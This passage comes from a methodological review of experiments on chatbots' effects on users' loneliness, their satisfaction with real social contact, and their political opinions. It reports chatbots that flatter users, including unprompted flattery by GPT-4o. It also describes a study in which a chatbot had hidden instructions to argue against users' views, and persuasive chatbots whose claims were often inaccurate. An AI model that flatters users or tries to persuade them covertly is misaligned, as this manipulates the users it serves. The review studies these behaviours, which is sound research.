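The treatment may also have changed how people reported their use. After two weeks of noticing every urge to open ChatGPT, treated participants have a new idea of what counts as a lot, and may want to believe that the effort did some good. The controls had no such experience, so the assignment itself would produce differential error, which randomisation does not prevent. A third possibility is that the survey was accurate for AI use in general and people cut back mainly on products other than ChatGPT, which the ChatGPT records leave out.

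The abstainers' recorded time fell by about 68 minutes over the two weeks, or roughly five minutes a day, compared with the period before the trial. Recorded use must have fallen by a similar proportion among the controls, since the difference between the groups was so small. Without a control group, the abstainers' fall could have been mistaken for a lasting effect.

### Taking AI away and adding it

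The Stanford team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. To qualify, people had to use Chrome, have used ChatGPT for at least a month, and use it as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day. They also had to be willing to stop using it for $40 a week, and 2,895 were. Someone who feels unable to spend an evening without a chatbot would probably refuse that offer, so the trial may have left out the people clinicians worry about most. It may also have favoured people who already wanted to cut down. The registered loneliness trial is designed to measure how much people would need to be paid to give up personal use for a week, which could show how far those who accept a low price differ from those who don't.

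The trial also estimates only the effect of two weeks without ChatGPT on established users. The effect of starting to use a chatbot could be smaller, because people who rely on ChatGPT for recipes and ideas need help during the break that they might once have managed without. It could also be larger, because a friendship that faded over two years of chatting is unlikely to recover in two weeks. The abstainers' friends and colleagues kept using their own chatbots. If those people had also stopped, they might have been more willing to help, or busier with their own problems.

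Trials that introduce AI must choose what to compare it with. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot did. This shows that the chatbot was a poor substitute for a person, but someone with nobody to text needs to know how it compares with not talking to anyone. The Stanford team notes that people who have never used AI are becoming harder to find, so trials of established users may soon be the main option.

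### Assigning the chatbot's behaviour

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving everyone a chatbot and randomising how it behaves, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomised sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They analysed 1,364 of the participants.

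All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers told the sycophantic one to affirm users' views and the challenging one to point out flaws in users' reasoning. For the neutral one, a second pass removed validating language from the replies, because the model tended to flatter without being asked. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. The conversations were about personal dilemmas, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because simple agreement could do harm. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

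The researchers set the number of sessions and limited their length, so participants had little choice about how much they used the chatbot. Participants also did not know which version they had, so they had less reason than the Stanford abstainers to give the answers the researchers might hope for.

People given the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for those given the neutral one (0.20 standard deviations, adjusted p = 0.022). They also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice, but they spent no less time with other people. The preference for advice was the only one of the trial's four primary outcomes that changed significantly. The other three were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and self-flattery. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure.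 The title's claim that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from a separate single-conversation experiment, in which 592 people predicted how hard it would be to make a friend, relative or partner understand them.

The researchers attribute 41% of the fall in satisfaction to a narrowing gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by other people. Participants were assigned the chatbot at random, but how well understood they felt was not randomised, and the same participants reported both this feeling and their satisfaction. The 41% estimate is therefore observational, like the link between minutes of use and loneliness in Fang's trial.

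About 16% of people in the chatbot groups missed at least one session, and 10% of the control group missed one of its two surveys. The team reports no significant difference in attrition between conditions, but its test statistic and p-value match a comparison of three groups, presumably the three with chatbots. That test suits the results above, which compare one chatbot with another. Any comparison with the control group would need more care, because if the four groups were about equal in size, a gap as large as 16% to 10% would arise by chance only about once in 100 trials.

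Participants could presumably still use their own chatbots at home, and ordinary chatbots flatter people too. If someone assigned the neutral version also used ChatGPT and it agreed with them, they got some of the treatment meant for the other group. This contamination would make the measured effect of sycophancy too small. The paper does not correct for it, which would require a record of what participants did on other services.

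Outside a trial, people can also choose a chatbot whose manner they like. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The three-week trial assigned that version regardless of preference, so its result averages over people who would choose it and people who wouldn't. The effect on those who would choose it could be stronger or weaker than that average. Researchers could ask participants which version they prefer before assigning one at random, then compare the effects by preference.

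## Persuasion and belief change: from one assigned conversation to everyday exposure

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers choose the chatbot and the issue, tell the chatbot which side to argue, randomly decide which participants talk to it, and keep the transcripts. Participants don't have to recall their chatbot use, which removes most of the errors in survey measures and makes exposure seem easy to measure.

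An experiment that assigns people to a persuasive conversation with a chatbot estimates its effect on those people. The effect of chatbots on an electorate also depends on how many voters have such a conversation, and on whether those voters respond as the participants did.

### What the experiments assigned

Much of this research builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed it for three rounds with a chatbot that argued against it, while others chatted about a neutral topic. Belief fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the effect was still there two months later. Across nine trials, such dialogues have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion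 has little effect on political views* by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026).

The largest study of political opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), which *Science* later published. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations with that combination contained about 22 checkable claims, compared with an average of 5.6, and about 30% of those 22 claims were inaccurate.

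Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*). The American conversations shifted preferences by up to about four points on a 100-point scale (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2025).

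How to interpret a chatbot's effect depends on the comparison group. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition with a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both persuaded people more than an unrelated video did, and by about the same amount. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell in both groups, and the two groups changed by nearly the same amount. Web search is the more useful comparison for everyday life, because someone who asks a chatbot about immigration would often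 have searched the web instead.

| Experiment | Conversation | Compared with | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 3 rounds | Chat on a neutral topic | Belief down about 20% | All of it at two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2–10 turns; average 7 turns, 9 minutes, 5.6 claims | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% at one month (GPT-4o) |
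| Lin and colleagues | 3–5 rounds, about 6 minutes (US) | Chatbot arguing for the rival | Up to about 4 points out of 100 (US) | About a third after more than a month |
| Chen and colleagues | Median of 4 turns by the participant and 258 words from the chatbot | Unrelated video | 0.36 points on a 5-point scale | 0.21 points at five weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | About 18 minutes on two topics | Web search | No difference | No follow-up |

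How much of a persuasive effect lasts depends on how researchers measure the opinion. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the effect on a three-question index remained after five weeks. The effect on the share of people who supported in-state tuition fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5 a month later, so 38% of it remained.

Luettgau and colleagues also found that a chatbot instructed to be persuasive changed beliefs no more than an ordinary one. However, the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the reported analysis compares belief in true and false statements regardless of which side it argued for, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

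### How long people talk, and who finishes

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns. Because they chose how long to talk, as participants in Fang's trial did, comparing long conversations with short ones would not show the effect of length.

The number of claims is a better measure of dose because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies, which produced different numbers of claims. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But a chatbot told to present facts also argues differently from one told to tell stories, so 0.30 is not a clean estimate of the effect of one more claim.

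Analysing only people who finish the chat can show an effect where none exists. Suppose a chatbot persuades nobody, and 500 of its 1,000 participants support a policy. If 200 of the 500 opponents close the window in annoyance and every supporter stays, 500 of the 800 finishers (62.5%) support the policy, compared with 50% of a control group that chatted about the weather.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 1.7% to 3.5% of people left after assignment. The researchers found some evidence that the losses differed between conditions, so they repeated the analysis with each missing final answer replaced by the person's starting answer, and the main results held. Losses are much larger when people are not filling in a survey. Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to talk to their chatbot, using adverts on Meta's platforms. Of the 102 people who wrote at least one message, 29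 never wrote a second.

### Assigned and chosen conversations

Of the about 8,250 users who saw the paid advert, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation with at least two messages. Chen and colleagues noticed from the transcripts that people recruited through Prolific for their experiments engaged more readily with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. An effect estimated on Prolific may therefore be larger than the effect on people reached by an advert.

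Researchers can measure the effect on people who would choose a political conversation by randomising who gets to choose. Suppose one group is assigned to discuss politics with a chatbot, a second to discuss something neutral, and a third chooses between the two. The groups then average 58, 50 and 50.3 points on a 100-point opinion scale, and 10% of the third group chose politics. The third group differs from the neutral group only because of that 10%, so the effect on them is 0.3 / 0.10, or 3 points. An ordinary experiment, which compares only the first two groups, would give an estimate of 8 points, mostly from people who would not have chosen to discuss politics.

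This calculation assumes that having a choice does not affect opinions. It also needs very large groups, because a difference of 0.3 points is hard to detect. A cheaper option, also used in studies of sycophantic chatbots, is to ask people what they would prefer before randomly assigning them a conversation. Researchers can then recruit extra people who prefer to talk about politics and estimate the effect on them directly, although a stated preference is only a rough guide to what people do at home.

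The choice of issue can raise the effect too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied whether disclosing persuasive intent weakens persuasion, used 60 policy positions chosen because chatbots had already moved people a lot on them. That choice suits the study's question, but the results would overstate the effect of chatbots on an average political issue.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

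The most quoted figure for chatbot use in an election is 13% of eligible British voters, from a survey of 2,499 people that Luettgau and colleagues ran just after the general election of July 2024. Their abstract says that these voters sought information relevant to their electoral choice in the week before the vote. But the survey asked more broadly whether people had consulted a chatbot in the past four weeks about "UK current affairs or political issues", including the election, so asking one about a strike would count. When the same survey asked people to pick their sources of political news from a list, 9% picked chatbots.

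Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, asked more specific questions in a survey the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. They found that 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, about 10% had used one to research parties' policies, and 7% had used one to help decide how to vote.

Usage records instead give the share of conversations that are about politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, uses data released by Anthropic to estimate that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures, which cover the last week of September. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used classifiers to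 sort 4.3 million public conversations from WildChat and two other collections. Most of the political ones were practical requests, such as explaining a document or drafting a text.

| Source | Share of conversations | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 0.01% | Requests for a voting recommendation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 0.51% | Elections or voting |
| Zu | 3.9% | Any political content in the user's messages, including dealings with public agencies |
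| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5.75% | Politics, public policy or social issues |

As with conversations about feelings, these percentages are shares of conversations, not of people. If 0.51% of all conversations concern elections, someone who has 30 conversations a month has a 14% chance of having at least one about elections that month. For voting recommendations the chance is 0.3%. Both estimates assume that political conversations are spread evenly among users. These conversations are more likely to come from a politically engaged minority, in which case fewer people have them.

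### From one conversation to a population

Four quantities turn the result of an experiment into an estimate for a population:

average shift in opinion = reach × chance of a relevant conversation × effect per conversation × persistence.

*Reach* is the share of the population that uses chatbots. The *chance of a relevant conversation* is the share of those users who have at least one conversation that could change the opinion in question. The *effect* is the average shift in opinion among users who have such a conversation. *Persistence* is the share of that shift that remains when it matters, for example on polling day.

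The British survey implies that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots and that 32% of those users asked them about politics or current affairs. Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 9.4 points, about 40% of which persisted. Multiplying these gives 0.41 × 0.32 × 9.4 × 0.40, or about half a point on a 100-point scale. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Average shift (points) |
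|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.49 |
| Reach: every voter uses a chatbot | 100% | 1.20 |
| Chance: enough to give 7% of all voters, as for help with voting in Scotland | 17% | 0.26 |
| Chance: only requests for a voting recommendation | 0.3% | 0.005 |
| Effect: the most persuasive chatbot | 15.9 points | 0.83 |
| Effect: 14% of the experimental one | 1.3 points | 0.07 |
| Persistence: as on the three-question index of Chen and colleagues | 57% | 0.70 |

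Reach and persistence can raise the estimate by at most about two and a half times, because neither can exceed 100%. The chance of a relevant conversation matters far more, because it varies a hundredfold across plausible definitions of "relevant". It is also the input that persuasion experiments never measure.

Even the first row is unlikely, because it assumes that every chatbot that answered a political question argued for the same side of the same issue, as forcefully as the chatbots in the experiments. Companies don't normally instruct chatbots to do this. If chatbots argued for different sides, or if people would have found the same information through a search engine, the average shift would be close to zero. People who seek out political conversations may also be harder to persuade than the average participant, as in the choice example, where their views moved 3 points instead of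 8.

The 14% in the table comes from Chen and colleagues. To compare chatbots with campaign adverts, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which gave a cost of $100 per persuaded voter for adverts, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots.

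This ranking depends almost entirely on the 1%. On Chen and colleagues' other assumptions, an advert's cost per vote is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives, which is about $7 at the median answer. Adverts become cheaper than every chatbot option once slightly more than 2% survives. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in the real world, which they acknowledge may favour it. Their conclusion that chatbots are harder to use at scale is much more reliable because it rests on how few people responded to the adverts.

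### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues came closest to measuring all four quantities in the same people. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

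The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). If people had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, the single conversation would have changed about 21% of votes and the eight weeks of persuasion about 1%.

Many people in the hidden persuasion group never encountered an argument. After five weeks, only a third had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily and were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

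Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Fading before the final survey may explain some of the rest. But if 40% of the open conversation's effect had persisted, the formula would predict 0.51 × 0.36 × 0.40, or 0.07 for the whole group, twice what the researchers found. The dose was also weaker, with a median of 54 words in sentences about basic income in a hidden persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. An effect per conversation measured in one kind of conversation therefore can't be applied to another kind.

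More exposure did not clearly lead to more opinion change either. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

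The experiment still does not set an upper limit on what a company could do, because its instructions were restrained and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. But even with these instructions, people were more likely than users of the unmodified chatbot to think it was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it.

### Belief change over months of ordinary use

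An eight-week experiment with a planted argument does not show how beliefs change when people bring their own concerns to a chatbot for a year. Small effects could add up over that time. If each conversation moves a belief by 1 point, and the effect fades by the same percentage each week so that 40% is left after four weeks, someone who has one such conversation a week would eventually be about 4.9 points from where they started. Someone who has one every four weeks would be about 1.7 points away. Real effects may fade faster at first, or repeated arguments may stop working, and an experiment with only one conversation cannot show which.

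Measuring how everyday chatbot use changes beliefs would require researchers to ask people about the same beliefs every week or two, starting before the conversations of interest, and to link the answers to dated transcripts that include the chatbot's replies. Asking beforehand helps detect reverse causation, as when someone asks a chatbot about a vaccine because they already suspect it is dangerous. Researchers would also have to code which side each reply took, with the errors that automatic labelling brings, and find out what people read on other chatbots.

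Outside events can also complicate measurement by changing both beliefs and conversations. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, more emotional and more ideologically extreme, while messages from other countries did not. A researcher following people through that week could easily mistake the election's effect for the chatbot's. Comparing each person's beliefs about subjects they discussed with their beliefs about subjects they did not would help, but only if the news had affected both sets of beliefs equally.

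Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income every week and logged every conversation on their platform. The hidden persuasion group did not differ detectably from the others in any of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment, and the estimates did not grow over time. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the treatment ended because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether it lasted. Participants could also use other chatbots, which the logs did not cover.

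No published study appears to have tracked users' beliefs over months of ordinary use of a commercial chatbot by linking surveys to logs. Linking the two is feasible, since Anthropic did so in its study of Claude users' well-being, but that study did not measure their beliefs.
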